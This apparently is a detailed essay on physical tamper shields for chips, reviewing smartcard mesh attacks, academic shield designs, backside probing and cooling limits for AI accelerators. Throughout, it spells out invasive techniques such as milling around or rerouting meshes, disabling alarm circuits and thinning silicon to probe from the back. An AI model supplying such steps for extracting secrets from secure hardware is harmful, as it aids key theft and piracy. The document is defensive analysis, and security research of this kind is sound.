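The talk didn't end the SLE66's certification either. sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* lists the first certificate for the SLE66CLX360PE, issued in January 2007, as valid until September 2019. BSI recommends regular reassessment because attack methods improve, but a new evaluation happens only if the manufacturer applies for one.

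### After the SLE66

Infineon responded in hardware with the SLE78, which BSI certified in 2010, according to Infineon (2010). The chip was meant to keep data encrypted even while the processor worked on it, so that recording the bus would be useless. Tarnovsky and Nohl described this as the latest step in a long contest. Attackers had read memories under a microscope, so designers encrypted the memories. Attackers then probed the wires that carried the decrypted data, so designers moved the decryption circuit into the processor. In 2011 Tarnovsky and Nohl weren't sure that a fully encrypted processor was possible.

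Their own method avoided the mesh. They took a smartcard chip apart and photographed it, then used software called Degate to reconstruct the circuit that decrypts the ROM. The key for this circuit was in the ROM too, so they could read it optically along with the program. No shield could raise an alarm, because the chip was already in pieces. They said this would work on most modern smartcards. The method yields the program, which is the same on every card, but not the secrets that an individual card stores in its rewritable memory. They proposed keeping the ROM's key in flash memory, which is much harder to read.

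Tarnovsky returned to TPMs in 2012 with a talk about one from ST, *Attacking TPM Part 2* (Tarnovsky, 2012). In the abstract, he promised to show "just how insecure these devices are" but gave no results. In 2013, he and a group of researchers in Berlin reached a chip's circuits through the silicon on the back, where there is no mesh.

Commercial laboratories have since made the analysis faster. Thomas (2015), in *Advanced IC Reverse Engineering Techniques*, reported on a smartcard chip that he described as state of the art and did not name. It had a shield, encrypted memory and its own internal clock. Thomas, who runs the French company Texplained, gave the project one person and one month:

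- Stripping the chip and photographing five layers, with 1,500 electron-microscope images of each, took less than two weeks.
- Software then needed another two weeks to trace the wiring, including the checks on its results.
- Finding the place to read the program, among some 22,000 logic cells, took a week and a half.

On an earlier chip, finding the right spot by hand had taken about two months of tracing. Thomas concluded that four needles would be enough to read the main memory. He also noted that the circuit that supplies the flash erase voltage is easy to recognise, and that an attacker could disable it so that an alarm erased nothing. But his slides present the read-out only as a plan, and he said its difficulty would depend partly on the shield, so the month covers the analysis and not the bypass.

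The thesis that describes the DirecTV card includes Texplained's photographs of other shields. One shield leaves a large open area directly above a block of memory. Another has oval loops whose middle section an attacker can remove, and a third shows a finished window two mesh lines wide. The student concludes that any shield can be bypassed with the right tool and "just a little time". The photographs come without working times, so they support the first half of that claim better than the second.

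### What the public record leaves out

Most of these accounts come from Tarnovsky. He or his company did the work on the ST16601, the Philips chip, the SLE66 and the 2010 comparison of ST and Infineon meshes, and he took part in the 2011 and 2013 research too. Flylogic and Texplained sold chip analysis, so they had a commercial reason to publicise successes and keep their methods secret. Researchers rarely present failed attempts, so the public record can't show what share of attempts succeed. Tarnovsky's 2008 claim that hackers had compromised every standard secure chip ever made can't be checked either.

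Manufacturers and evaluation laboratories publish even less. Infineon's attack on its own chips became public only because Tarnovsky's talk led journalists to ask about it. The consultant John Walker had spent 20 years using ion beams to analyse chip security for several companies, including work on a highly certified bank-card chip. Clients keep most such work private. Thomas argued that certification mostly leaves out invasive attacks because they take so many resources, but Infineon's account of its own testing suggests that this wasn't true everywhere.

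Pirates don't publish their methods either, but they sell products. In *On the Impact of Automating the IC Analysis Process*, Thomas and Nedospasov mention counterfeit game controllers and printer cartridges that a console or printer can't distinguish from the originals. A manufacturer who finds such a clone knows that someone obtained the secret, but not whether they got through the shield or found a cheaper way.

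The H speculated in 2010, without offering evidence, that intelligence agencies might already be using attacks like Tarnovsky's. This is a reasonable guess, since the tools could be rented and an agency can afford people with the same skills, but no public case confirms it.

The record is missing failed attacks, which makes shields look weaker than they are, and work by governments and industry, which makes the best attackers look less capable than they are. I'd take the cases as proof that a skilled person with rented equipment can open a shielded chip, but I wouldn't use them to estimate the average time or cost.

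The chips were also old designs by the time anyone described opening them. The ST16601 was 13 years old, and the SLE66 still followed a layout from about 1998. The smallest feature size reported for an opened mesh in these accounts is 0.18 µm, and Flylogic never documented that claim. None of these cases tested a shield on a modern processor, where an attacker would face much finer wires and many more layers.

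## Can a shield be designed to resist rerouting?

To reroute a mesh, an attacker has to work out which pieces of wire carry the same signal, reach them, and join them without disrupting that signal. Researchers have tried to make each step harder. A randomly routed shield lays out the wires in irregular paths, so that an observer can't easily match them up. A cipher-driven shield sends bits the attacker can't predict along every wire. An internal shield runs the monitored wires below other wiring, so an ion beam has to cut through more to reach them. Layout hardening leaves out the mesh and rearranges the chip's ordinary wires to cover the critical ones.

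| Design | Against bypass | Against rerouting | Against disabling | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random routing | No help | Slows the tracing of wires | No help | Proof that a layout exists, software runs |
| Cipher-driven | No help | Helps only because each line is separate | No help | Proof about the signals, 65 nm chips measured for side effects |
| Internal shield | Complete up to an aspect ratio of about 5 | Harder to reach, but not measured | Covers the comparator | Layout metric |
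| Layout hardening | Partial | No monitored signal to preserve | No alarm to disable | Layout metric, one 65 nm chip measured for power |

### Tangling the wires

Briais and colleagues designed their random shield after Tarnovsky's company had published photographs of commercial meshes whose signals an observer could follow by eye. Their program works roughly like this:

1. Mark every position in the top two metal layers where a vertical connection could go, and treat these positions as the points of a grid.
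2. Find a closed loop that visits every point exactly once, so that the mesh leaves no position empty and never touches itself.
3. Make the loop irregular.
4. Cut the loop into several pieces and send unrelated random bits through each one.

The program cuts the loop into pieces last because, if it laid the pieces one at a time, an early piece could wall off part of the grid. The shield would then split into isolated patches instead of mixing its signals over the whole area.

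The paper proves that such a loop exists for any rectangular grid with an even number of points. The number must be even because a loop takes one step per point. If the points are coloured like a chessboard, each step changes colour, so a loop that returns to its start must have an even number of steps. The paper constructs the loop by zigzagging across a flat sheet of points and folding it into layers. The proof guarantees that the program will always produce a layout, but not that the layout will be hard for an attacker to trace.

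To tangle the loop, the program repeatedly swaps the connections between two neighbouring parallel stretches of wire. One swap splits the loop in two and a second joins it up again. The program scores how evenly the wire is spread over the three directions (along the chip, across it, and between layers), up to a maximum of 1.585 bits, and keeps the changes that raise the score. A mesh of 512 points in 10 pieces went from 0.55 to 1.56 in about four seconds. For a DES encryption unit of 21,000 square micrometres, the program took almost four hours to reach 1.55, but it was an unoptimised script, and Briais and colleagues expected a proper version to run about a hundred times faster. They suggested covering larger areas with tiles. A chip 2 millimetres square would need about 190 tiles the size of the DES unit.

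The score is a weak measure of security because it only measures how evenly the wire uses the three directions. A regular staircase also uses its directions evenly, but an observer could follow it at a glance. Attackers can also trace wires with software. Thomas's software traced the wiring of a whole smartcard chip from photographs in two weeks. The factory prints the same layout on every chip of a type, so an attacker only has to do this work once. Briais and colleagues saw this problem and suggested that a future shield could cut its loop in different places according to a random value, but they didn't design one.

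They also argued that opening a window ten positions square would require reverse-engineering nearly the whole shield, which seems too optimistic. An attacker needs to know how the pieces connect elsewhere only to find the shortest possible new wires. To route each wire around the window, the attacker only needs to see how the wires connect inside it. If the wire is spread evenly over the three directions, about a third of the possible links across the window's edge would be in use, leaving about 27 wire ends to connect, or 13 wires to reroute. At a 90% success rate per connection, an attacker would make all 27 connections about 6% of the time. A window three positions square needs only about 8 connections, which raises the chance to 43%.

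The size of these windows depends on the mesh spacing, which the paper reports inconsistently. It gives a spacing of 97 nanometres, which a 130-nanometre process couldn't manufacture, but the areas and point counts in its results imply about 1.1 micrometres. At that spacing, a window three positions square would be about 3 micrometres wide, the size of the holes Tarnovsky made in the SLE66. The spacing also determines whether the attacker needs to reroute at all. If half of the 1.1 micrometres is wire and half is gap, an attacker could make a hole up to about 1.6 micrometres wide without severing a wire. The attacker in the earlier example, with an aspect ratio of 8.3 and a target 5 micrometres down, needs a hole only 0.6 micrometres wide.

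Random routing slows the first attack on a new chip, and that can count towards the chip's certification. Common Criteria evaluators score the effort of identifying an attack as well as carrying it out, so a mesh that is slow to trace gets a better score even if it is easy to defeat afterwards. Briais and colleagues defended their design on these grounds, which is a reasonable defence for a smartcard maker that needs the certificate.

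### Bits that nobody can predict

With a cipher-driven shield, by contrast, the attacker may know exactly where every wire goes but can't guess what it carries. In *Cryptographically Secure Shield for Security IPs Protection*, Ngo, Danger and colleagues (2017) combined a lightweight block cipher (one designed for small circuits) with mesh lines that each carry their own bits. They wrote that the structure "can be proven secure against state-of-the-art invasive attacks".

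They also used test chips made in STMicroelectronics's 65-nanometre process to measure how the shield affects the circuits it protects: an AES encryption unit, a random number generator, a secure clock, and a circuit that derives a chip's identity from small manufacturing differences. Some of these circuits depend on tiny electrical effects, which thousands of wires switching overhead might disturb. They also studied how the shield affects attacks that work out a key from the chip's power consumption. These measurements help a designer decide whether the shield can go into a product, but they don't show whether it keeps an ion beam out.

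The cipher adds a lot of overhead to a small circuit. When Wang and colleagues at the University of Florida put a shield driven by the SIMON cipher over single AES and DES units, power, area and wiring each rose by about 400%. Most of the increase comes from the generator and the logic around it, so the percentage would fall if one generator served a larger area.

### What "provably secure" assumes

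A proof can show that predicting the next bit of a cipher-driven shield is as hard as breaking the cipher. This rules out guessing or replaying the bits, provided the generator starts from a fresh secret seed each time. The proof offers little assurance against an attacker who doesn't need to predict the bits, and all three routes in the earlier section can avoid prediction.

In a bypass, the hole cuts no wire, so the comparator receives the right bits whatever they are. In the Florida tests, a cipher-driven mesh still left about 40% of the critical wiring exposed, because exposure depends on the width and spacing of the mesh wires, not the signals in them.

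An attacker who reroutes a shield line passes the real bits along a new path, so unpredictable bits don't stop him. Tarnovsky rerouted the SLE66 mesh despite the random data that Infineon advertised. The independent lines in Ngo and colleagues' design help because an attacker has to route each one around the hole separately. The work this takes depends on the number and spacing of the lines, and the cipher doesn't add to it.

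The proof is weakest against attacks that disable the shield, because it must assume that the comparator compares the two copies correctly and that someone acts on the result. The reference copy of the bits reaches the comparator right beside the copy from the mesh, so an attacker who can edit the chip there already has the correct bits and doesn't have to predict them.

So "provably secure" is accurate for an attacker who tampers only with the mesh wires and whose beam is too coarse to fit between them, but real attackers with an ion beam can usually do more.

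A shield that combined random routing with a cipher would still have the gaps between its wires and the single alarm.

### Using the chip's own wires as the shield

*A Physical Design Flow against Front-side Probing Attacks by Internal Shielding*, by Wang, Shi and colleagues in the Florida group, describes a shield that needs no pattern generator and does not take up the top layer. The shield consists of wires that the chip already needs for its normal work, extended over the critical circuits in a middle layer. The chip compares each wire with a second copy in a lower layer. The wires above the shield obstruct anyone trying to reach it. A longer journal article with the same title (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019) revises the method.

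The designer first names the wires that carry the secret, such as the key, and the program then looks for other wires that would reveal it. For example, if a logic gate combines a key bit with a message bit using XOR, which outputs 1 if its inputs differ, an attacker who sets the message bit to 0 can read the key bit from the gate's output. The program scores each wire by dividing the information it leaks by one plus the difficulty of getting the secret to that point. A wire that depends on b secret bits counts as leaking b/2^(b−1), which is 1 for two bits, 0.5 for four and 0.06 for eight, so wires that mix many key bits soon score too low to be protected. With the recommended threshold, the program protected everything within two gates of the key, which came to 384 wires in the AES unit and 200 in the DES unit.

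Next, the program chooses the shield wires. A suitable wire meets five conditions:

- it carries nothing secret, because the shield wires themselves are unprotected
- it changes value often
- it is 1 about as often as it is 0
- an attacker can't easily set it from outside
- its signal can arrive slightly late without slowing the chip

In the AES unit, 136 wires qualified, and the shield used 64 of them. The program gathers the secret circuits into a compact rectangle and places the comparator next to it. It puts the gates that drive the shield wires at one end and the gates that receive their signals at the other, so the wires must cross everything in between.

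### How complete the coverage is

Both versions used the same AES and DES units and the same academic library of 32-nanometre design rules. The first paper's best-known result is a 90% reduction in exposed area for 5% more chip area, and the second's is complete protection for under 3% more. Each result holds only under certain conditions.

| | First version | 2019 version, shield in one layer |
|---|---|---|
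| With a coarse beam | 90% less area exposed, at an aspect ratio of 1 | None exposed, at aspect ratios below 5 |
| With the best beam considered | 78% less (AES), 55% less (DES) | At most 5% exposed, at an aspect ratio of 10 |
| Extra chip area | 2.3% (AES), 4.7% (DES) | Under 3% |
| Extra power | 5.9% (AES), 15.2% (DES) | Under 3% |
| Extra wiring | 16.9% (AES), 39.6% (DES) | Not part of the "under 3%" claim |

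Ion beams had reached an aspect ratio of 12 by 1999, so the 90% reduction in exposed area applies to few real attackers. The 55% to 78% reduction against the best beam is more useful, and it is still far better than the reduction of less than 18% from the ordinary top-layer mesh that the researchers evaluated for comparison.

The improvement between the versions also comes partly from a changed assumption about the attacker. In the first paper, the attacker only had to avoid cutting completely through a shield wire. The second assumes the more careful attacker described earlier, so its model counts a near miss as a detection. For the same shield and target layers, this change alone raised the highest aspect ratio the shield could stop from 1.64 to 3.61. Wang and colleagues argue that a partial cut or a near miss can slow the signal enough to disrupt the comparator, and that a sensible attacker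 would leave some margin for error. But a digital comparator can wait for a slow signal, and a patient attacker with spare chips can risk leaving little margin.

At an aspect ratio of 10, a second shield layer reduced the exposed area to 2% and completely covered half of the AES wires and 60% of the DES wires. Wang and colleagues argue that this is enough to protect a long key, because the attacker would still have to guess the remaining bits. But if an attacker could read half of a 128-bit AES key, a machine testing a trillion keys a second could try every value of the other 64 bits in about seven months. The unit also has about three protected wires for every key bit, so a bit whose main wire is covered may be readable elsewhere. The researchers estimate that an attacker can usually place at most eight probes at once, so reading 64 bits would be slow but possible, particularly if the key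 stays the same between attempts.

Joining shield wires that lie three layers down is harder than joining them at the surface, because the wires above the shield are in the way. Wang and colleagues did not quantify this difference. In other work they had proposed measuring resistance to rerouting by the length of new wire an attacker must add, and applying that measure here would have been informative.

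Doing without a generator also has drawbacks. An AES unit that encrypts the same message with the same key produces the same internal signals every time, unless the designer adds random masking. None of the five conditions requires signals to differ between runs, so an attacker could in principle record them once and play them back. The signals on the shield wires also stop changing when the AES unit is idle. The test circuits had the key built into their wiring, so it was present whenever the chip had power, even when the shield signals were not changing. A product that loads its key only just before use would avoid this second problem.

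### The alarm wire again

Of the designs so far, only the internal shield deals with the control circuit. Its program treats the comparator's wires as targets and puts them under the shield along with the key. This is an improvement on the random and cipher-driven shields.

The shield's protection ends at the comparator. In the first paper, the comparator sends its alarm to the processor, which takes "appropriate actions" such as stopping the chip or erasing the secrets. The alarm therefore leaves the protected rectangle, and the response depends on a processor that an attacker may already have stopped or glitched. The second paper doesn't mention a processor or specify a path for the alarm. A designer could extend the shield over the alarm wire and the circuit that erases the keys, and could add the start-up test described earlier. Neither change should add much overhead compared with the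 shield itself, but the published figures don't include them.

### Hardening the layout instead

Since 2022, much of the work on ordinary chips has moved to a broader aim called security closure. Designers already adjust a layout until it meets its targets for speed, power and area, and security closure adds security targets. These are mostly meant to stop a dishonest factory from hiding extra circuits in gaps in the layout, and secondarily to protect against probing.

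A 2022 design contest defined the problem for this work. Teams received the layouts of twelve circuits, mostly ciphers, and had to make them harder to attack without making them slower or larger. To score resistance to probing, the judges measured how much of the critical circuitry was exposed from directly above. This measure is cruder than the Florida group's because it doesn't account for how narrow a hole the attacker can make.

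The contest ended with four teams tied on perfect scores. They had noticed that one sheet of metal over the whole chip hides everything beneath it. Eslami, Perez and Pagliarini (2023), who were one of the four teams, describe this trick in *SALSy* and say that it has no practical or academic merit. An attacker can drill through the sheet without setting off an alarm, because no circuit monitors it.

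The SALSy proposal moves critical wires down to the second and third metal layers and routes everything else above them in double-width wires. It also widens the wires that distribute the clock. These changes are meant to ensure that anyone drilling down breaks something the chip needs, so the chip stops working. In one of the test circuits, a small cipher called PRESENT, changing the layers and widths accounted for almost all of the improvement.

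Wider wires may not help as much as the judges' measure implies, because a hole must remove a wire's whole width to sever it. If the wires fill a third of their spacing, doubling their width means a hole must be a quarter wider before it severs one. An attacker can drill through the middle of a wide wire, line the hole with insulator and leave the edges carrying the signal. The measure would still count the wire's full width as covering what lies beneath.

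SALSy has been used on a manufactured chip, which Eslami and colleagues describe as a first for work on security closure. Their 65-nanometre, one-square-millimetre chip held four ciphers, each in an ordinary and a hardened version. The commercial factory's rules were stricter than the contest's, so the researchers had to drop several techniques. The hardened versions had between 18.5% and 57% less exposed area than the ordinary ones. The paper's text gives 43% for the best case, PRESENT, but the scores in its results table work out at 57%. The researchers measured 20 of their 100 chips. Hardening raised power use during operation by about 2% or less and idle power by between 1.7% and 15.9%.

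*A Zero-overhead Flow for Security Closure* (Eslami, Johara and colleagues, 2025) aims to remove even this overhead. Its program first optimises the chip as a commercial designer would. It then moves critical wires to lower layers for as long as that reduces the exposure, and finally widens other wires until no room is left. It undoes any change that breaks a manufacturing rule. Because the program uses only spare space, it adds almost no overhead. The worst result among the twelve contest circuits was a 0.64% rise in a combined score for power, speed and area. On a larger design with 64 small processors, one of which needed protection, power rose by 0.2%.

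The benefit is also small. On the contest's scale, where 1 is the organisers' original layout, the twelve circuits' average exposure fell from 0.87 before the program's probing steps to 0.78 after them. The best case improved by a quarter and the worst by less than 1%. The paper's claim of "zero overhead" is fair, but its claim of "robust security closure" is hard to reconcile with circuits that keep more than three quarters of their original exposure on average. The paper applies stricter manufacturing rules than the contest but uses the same scoring formula, which a useless sheet of metal can satisfy.

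The 2025 paper compares its method with seven earlier approaches, only three of which address probing. Hardening adds little overhead to a chip that holds secrets, and it makes some wires harder to reach. It has no comparator or alarm, so a chip that survives the drilling will keep working with the probe in place.

Researchers would learn more from attacking a finished chip than from another layout score. SALSy's 80 unmeasured chips would have suited such a test. A laboratory could mill holes above the critical wires of the ordinary and hardened versions and record how often each version still encrypted correctly. Ten hours on an ion beam cost about $1,400 to $4,500 at the university rates quoted earlier, although a 65-nanometre chip might need a better instrument than those rates cover.

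## Does a mesh help when the attack comes from the back of the chip?

A mesh above the transistors does almost nothing against an attacker who comes through the silicon below them. From that side, the attacker reaches the transistors first, then the lowest wires, and the mesh last, if at all. The mesh wires stay intact, so the comparator keeps receiving the right bits and raises no alarm, regardless of the wires' width and spacing.

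For a long time few people attacked chips from the back, partly because it looks harder. In a 2013 talk at the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, Dmitry Nedospasov, then a doctoral student in Berlin, explained why it isn't. According to the transcript, an attacker has to remove about 300 micrometres of silicon from the back, compared with about 10 micrometres of material from the front. But the silicon contains no circuits until the last few micrometres, so there is little to damage. Nedospasov said that most chips survive thinning to about 10 micrometres and only run a little warmer.

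Thinning also lets the attacker make a much narrower hole. The attacker can first thin a broad area and then use the narrow beam only for the silicon that remains. If that silicon is 100 nanometres thick, an aspect ratio of 8 gives a hole about 12 nanometres wide, almost fifty times narrower than the roughly 0.6 µm front-side hole in the earlier example.

### Flip-chip packaging turns the back towards the attacker

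Large processors need thousands of electrical connections, more than fit around the edge of a chip. Manufacturers therefore cover the front with small solder bumps and mount the chip face down, which is called flip-chip packaging. The back then faces up, towards the cooler, which helps cooling because heat leaves through the silicon without crossing the layers of wiring and glass.

Flip-chip mounting also helps an attacker, because the back of the silicon sits directly under the cooler and any metal lid. *Si Substrate Backside* (Nagata and Miki, 2024) calls the backside an emerging attack surface for secure chips. Nedospasov said that an attacker might be able to thin a flip-chip processor without taking it off its circuit board.

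When a large processor is mounted face down on the board, its front is hard to reach even without a mesh. Nedospasov estimated that an Intel processor had about 15 metal layers and said an attacker would spend too much time moving signals out of the way. A top-layer mesh therefore guards the side that is already better protected.

### The 2013 attack

*Breaking and entering through the silicon* (Helfmeier, Nedospasov and colleagues, 2013) described how to reach a chip's wires from the back. Tarnovsky worked with researchers from Berlin's Technical University. They attacked a low-security Atmel chip common in TiVo video recorders, according to Spybusters' *"Secure" Integrated Circuit Chip Salami'ed into Spilling Secrets* (2013).

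The researchers thinned the chip to about 30 micrometres and used infrared images to locate the circuits through the silicon. They then cut a path with an ion beam between the transistors to a wire in the third metal layer, and deposited metal so that a needle could make contact with the wire from outside. The first attempt joined two wires by mistake, but they separated them with the same beam. Nedospasov recalled Tarnovsky calling it the dirtiest ion-beam work he had ever seen, but the chip still worked.

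The group also changed circuits from the back. Some chips identify themselves by the pattern of 0s and 1s that appears in their memory at power-up, which depends on tiny manufacturing differences. By removing or thinning individual transistors, the group could make another chip's memory start with a chosen pattern. An attacker with this ability can force signals as well as read them.

Spybusters reported that the team thought the method would also work on highly secure chips. That is a safe inference for the mesh, since no mesh covers the back of the chip. But the TiVo chip was a low-security part, so the experiment gives little evidence of how the method would fare against encrypted memory or light sensors. Nedospasov expected few problems on chips with features of 90 nanometres or larger, and more at 45 nanometres.

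The work is also harder to repeat than his talk suggests. In a master's thesis with the Netherlands Forensic Institute, *Backside contacting of individual signals in multilayer ICs for chip forensics*, van der Biezen (2024) developed a similar process for recovering evidence from chips. Each step was possible without losing the stored data, but too few chips survived to complete a contact on a working one. If 70% of chips survive each of six steps, for example, only about 12% survive all six.

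### Do smaller transistors make it harder?

In *Contact-to-Silicide Probing Attacks on Integrated Circuits and Countermeasures*, Covic, Shi and colleagues calculated whether the attack would still work on 14, 10 and 7 nanometre chips. In their model, the attacker connects to the transistor's silicide instead of the wires. Silicide is a conducting layer that covers the transistor's two end terminals and is larger than the contact above it.

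Transistors of these generations have one or more upright fins of silicon, and designers add fins to make a transistor stronger. Covic and colleagues asked how many fins two neighbouring transistors need before an attacker can contact both without joining the two contacts:

| Chip generation | Aspect ratio 3 | Aspect ratio 5 | Aspect ratio 8 | Aspect ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nm | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
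| 10 nm | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 nm | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Shrinking the transistors helps a little, since at 7 nanometres even the best beam can't contact two neighbouring single-fin transistors. But an attacker who needs only one signal can still reach almost any single transistor in the model. These results are calculated from simplified design rules and allow only 10 nanometres for operator error. Current accelerators have smaller transistors than any in the table.

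### Reading a chip with light

An attacker may not need to touch a wire, because silicon is transparent to infrared light. Nedospasov described two ways of using this. In the first, a sensitive camera shows which parts of a chip are active. A transistor gives off a photon only about once in 10,000 switches, so the chip has to repeat the same operation millions of times. Nedospasov's group needed about a year to find a place where the data bus was visible. In the second, faster method, the researchers lowered the supply from about 1.8 to 0.6 volts, which stopped the chip but preserved its memory, and scanned it with a laser. The laser changed the supply current slightly, by an amount that depended on whether the cell under it held a 0 or a 1. Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues say in *Is Backside the New Backdoor in Modern SoCs?* that optical methods can reveal the contents of memory, cache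 and registers.

Optical probing cuts no wire and adds no capacitance, so neither a front-side mesh nor a probing detector registers it. A chip held at 0.6 volts can't run its checks, but a voltage sensor that erased the keys as the supply fell would stop the second method. Covic and colleagues note that manufacturers build recent chips on heavily doped silicon, which blocks infrared light, so the attacker has to thin the chip first. A shield on the back could detect the thinning.

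### What a kilowatt demands of a shield

Researchers have proposed several ways to protect the back, mostly for smartcards and small connected devices. On an accelerator, whatever covers the back also has to let the heat out. The extra temperature difference across a layer is

ΔT = q × d / k,

where q is the heat flow per unit area, d is the layer's thickness and k is its thermal conductivity. A kilowatt spread evenly over a die of 800 square millimetres gives a heat flow of 1.25 watts per square millimetre. With typical conductivities, some possible layers compare as follows:

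| Layer | Thickness | Conductivity, W/(m·K) | Extra temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 300 µm | 150 | 2.5 °C |
| Copper | 10 µm | 400 | 0.03 °C |
| Silicon oxide | 1 µm | 1.4 | 0.9 °C |
| Plain polymer | 20 µm | 0.2 | 125 °C |

Real chips have hot spots where the heat flow is several times higher, so a designer would want a wide margin. Metal and thin glass are affordable, but a plain polymer film is not. No one appears to have tested any of the four main proposals at this heat flow, so the last column of the next table is a judgement from the materials:

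| Defence | Fabricated? | Attacked? | Under a kilowatt cooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal serpentine in the package | Yes, prototypes | Yes, with chemicals, ion beam and infrared laser | Unlikely in its present form |
| Copper line buried in the silicon | Yes, on a 130 nm chip | Yes, with needles and lasers, but no ion beam | Plausible |
| Back-side shield with many vias | No | No | Plausible |
| Shield wires above and below the critical wires | Yes, on a 65 nm chip | Only from the front | Yes, since it leaves the surface alone |

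### A serpentine in the package

The French research institute CEA-Leti developed a shield that is added during packaging. A metal line winds back and forth between two polymer layers, one of them opaque to infrared light. The operator of an ion beam needs infrared images to navigate, so the opaque layer presumably blocks their view. Metal-filled holes through the chip, called through-silicon vias, connect the line to circuits on the front that check it. Deep cavities at random positions make the chip break if someone tampers with it, and a metal screen on top protects against lasers.

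Of the four proposals, this one has faced the widest range of attacks. CEA-Leti says the shield "appears to be effective", but its announcement gives no figures, such as how many prototypes withstood each attack.

The polymers make it a poor fit for an accelerator because they conduct heat poorly. The two layers together would have to be thinner than 1 µm to add less than 5 °C. Polymers with a conductive filler might conduct heat 15 times better, and 20 µm of such a material would add about 8 °C. The cavities are a second problem because they make the chip break easily. A large cooler presses on the chip, and the chip expands and contracts as its workload changes, so it could break without any attack.

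### Copper buried in the silicon

In *Si-Backside Protection Circuits Against Physical Security Attacks on Flip-Chip Devices* (2020), Miki, Nagata and colleagues put the shield inside the silicon. They thinned the wafer to 40 µm, etched a winding trench into the back and filled it with copper 10 µm thick. Each line is 15 µm wide, with 10 µm gaps, and vias connect the ends of the path to the front. A small current flows through the copper whenever the chip is on. If someone cuts the line, the current stops, the voltage at the detector rises and a latch records the alarm. The detector takes up 300 square micrometres, or 0.0025% of the 12-square-millimetre chip.

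The researchers mounted the chip face down on a circuit board and tested three attacks:

- They placed a needle on the back while the chip computed digital signatures. On bare silicon the signal showed when each step of the computation began. With the copper in place, its strength at the telltale frequency fell more than 400-fold.
- They aimed an infrared laser at the back. Over the copper it had no effect, but over the gaps it disturbed the silicon, so designers have to place the sensitive registers under the lines.
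- They cut the copper with a green laser, and the detector raised the alarm immediately.

Miki and colleagues didn't try an ion beam, which would probably get through. A hole 40 µm deep at an aspect ratio of 8.3 is less than 5 µm wide and fits easily into a 10 µm gap. For such a hole to be sure to cut a line, the lines and gaps would have to shrink to about 1.6 µm or less. Miki and colleagues expect later versions to be fine enough to stop an ion beam. Their needle result also depends on the size of the tip. Tips are normally more than 30 µm wide and can't fit between the lines, but Nedospasov's group used a 1 µm needle.

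The detector has the same weakness as ST's old meshes because it checks for a constant condition, in this case a low voltage. An attacker could remove the copper and connect the detector's via to ground, which would keep the voltage low. The researchers suggest adding a dummy line at high voltage, so that a careless connection raises the alarm. They describe no alarm for cutting the dummy line, which an attacker could probably do first. Sending random bits through the copper would be a better fix, but it would require a generator and a comparator.

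The design looks compatible with a powerful cooler because copper conducts heat better than the silicon it replaces. The lines would need a thin insulating layer on top so that a metallic thermal paste couldn't short them, but 1 µm of oxide would raise the chip's temperature by only about a degree. Thinning the chip to 40 µm is a bigger concern, since thicker silicon spreads heat sideways from hot spots better. The prototype doesn't show whether the design could be cooled on an accelerator, because its signature circuit drew only 21.6 milliamperes, which at a supply of 1.5 volts produces less than one hundredth of an accelerator's heat per square millimetre.

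### A back-side shield with half a million vias

Covic and colleagues proposed a shield closer to the front-side kind, with a pattern generator, a comparator and many metal lines on the back. They suggested checking the lines' electrical properties as well as the bits they carry. They calculated that the shield would add 16% to the area of a 322-square-millimetre Intel server processor, because vias 10 µm wide, repeating every 25 µm in both directions, take up (10/25)² of the surface. The chip would need about 518,000 vias.

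A shield could work with far fewer vias. If each line ran straight across the 18-millimetre die with one via at each end, 720 lines would need 1,440 vias, which would take up less than 0.05% of the area. The extra vias in a denser shield make it harder to repair, because an attacker who opens a window 100 µm wide removes about 16 of them and has to replace the connections. The 16% figure therefore applies to a very dense shield and shouldn't be treated as the minimum for protecting the back.

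Covic and colleagues also considered an attack on their design in which the attacker strips the lines, thins the chip to 20 µm and prints new lines by lithography, which needs a cleanroom. Thinning shortens the vias and so lowers their resistance, which is hard to correct without also changing the capacitance between lines. They conclude that the effort would deter attackers at reasonable cost, but they give no times or prices.

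They don't consider a single deep hole between the lines. A hole through 200 µm of silicon at an aspect ratio of 8.3 would be 24 µm wide, while a hole centred on a gap has to be 35 µm wide to sever a line. In principle the shield would not detect the narrower hole, though hitting one tiny transistor at the bottom of it would be very difficult.

Metal lines and vias would let the heat through, but the heat would interfere with the electrical measurements. Copper's resistance rises by about 0.4% per degree, so a chip that warms by 60 °C between idle and full load would change the resistance reading by about 24%. Comparing neighbouring lines would cancel much of this change. Checking only the bits carried by the lines would be almost unaffected by heat, but it would miss a carefully rebuilt shield.

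Miki and colleagues also mention bonding two shielded chips back to back so that each covers the other's silicon. On an accelerator, this would put the second chip and its wiring between the hot transistors and the cooler.

### Shield wires above and below

In *iPROBE*, Gao, Rahman and colleagues extended the internal shield described in the previous section to both sides of the critical wires. Their program puts these wires in the middle layers and runs monitored wires above them, in layer 8, and below them, in layer 2. The chip's surface doesn't change, so the cooler works as before. On four cipher circuits in the 32-nanometre academic library, the double shield added at most 1% to signal delays, 1.6% to area and 8% to power.

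Its protection depends on where the critical wire runs. The table gives the highest aspect ratio that the double shield stops:

| Critical wire in layer | Attack from the front | Attack from the back |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 5.6 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 8.7 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 10.7 |

Against a beam with an aspect ratio of 8.3, only wires in layers 6 and 7 are safe from attack through the back of the chip, and none are safe from the front. Gao and colleagues give the overall reduction in exposed area as 60% in one part of their paper and nearly 80% in another.

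They also made a 65-nanometre test chip with a protected and an unprotected AES unit, and milled holes to the same six signals in each. All the holes in the protected unit crossed shield wires. The researchers inferred that the comparators would raise an alarm, but didn't show this on a running chip. They attacked only from the front, with a beam whose aspect ratio was about 2.3, so the experiment didn't test the back-side shield.

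The shield also starts too far from the back. An attacker can contact the transistor driving a protected wire without reaching layer 2, where the shield begins. Gao and colleagues count transistors as an obstacle that reduces the exposed area by up to 10%, but Covic and colleagues' attack targets the transistors. For the lowest layers, Gao and colleagues refer to separate protection in the silicon. An internal shield also doesn't detect thinning, so it doesn't protect against optical probing. Copper in the back would make the attacker cut or rebuild a monitored line before thinning the chip, and the internal wires could then guard against a hole made through the gaps in the copper.

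## What physical protection do AI accelerators have today?

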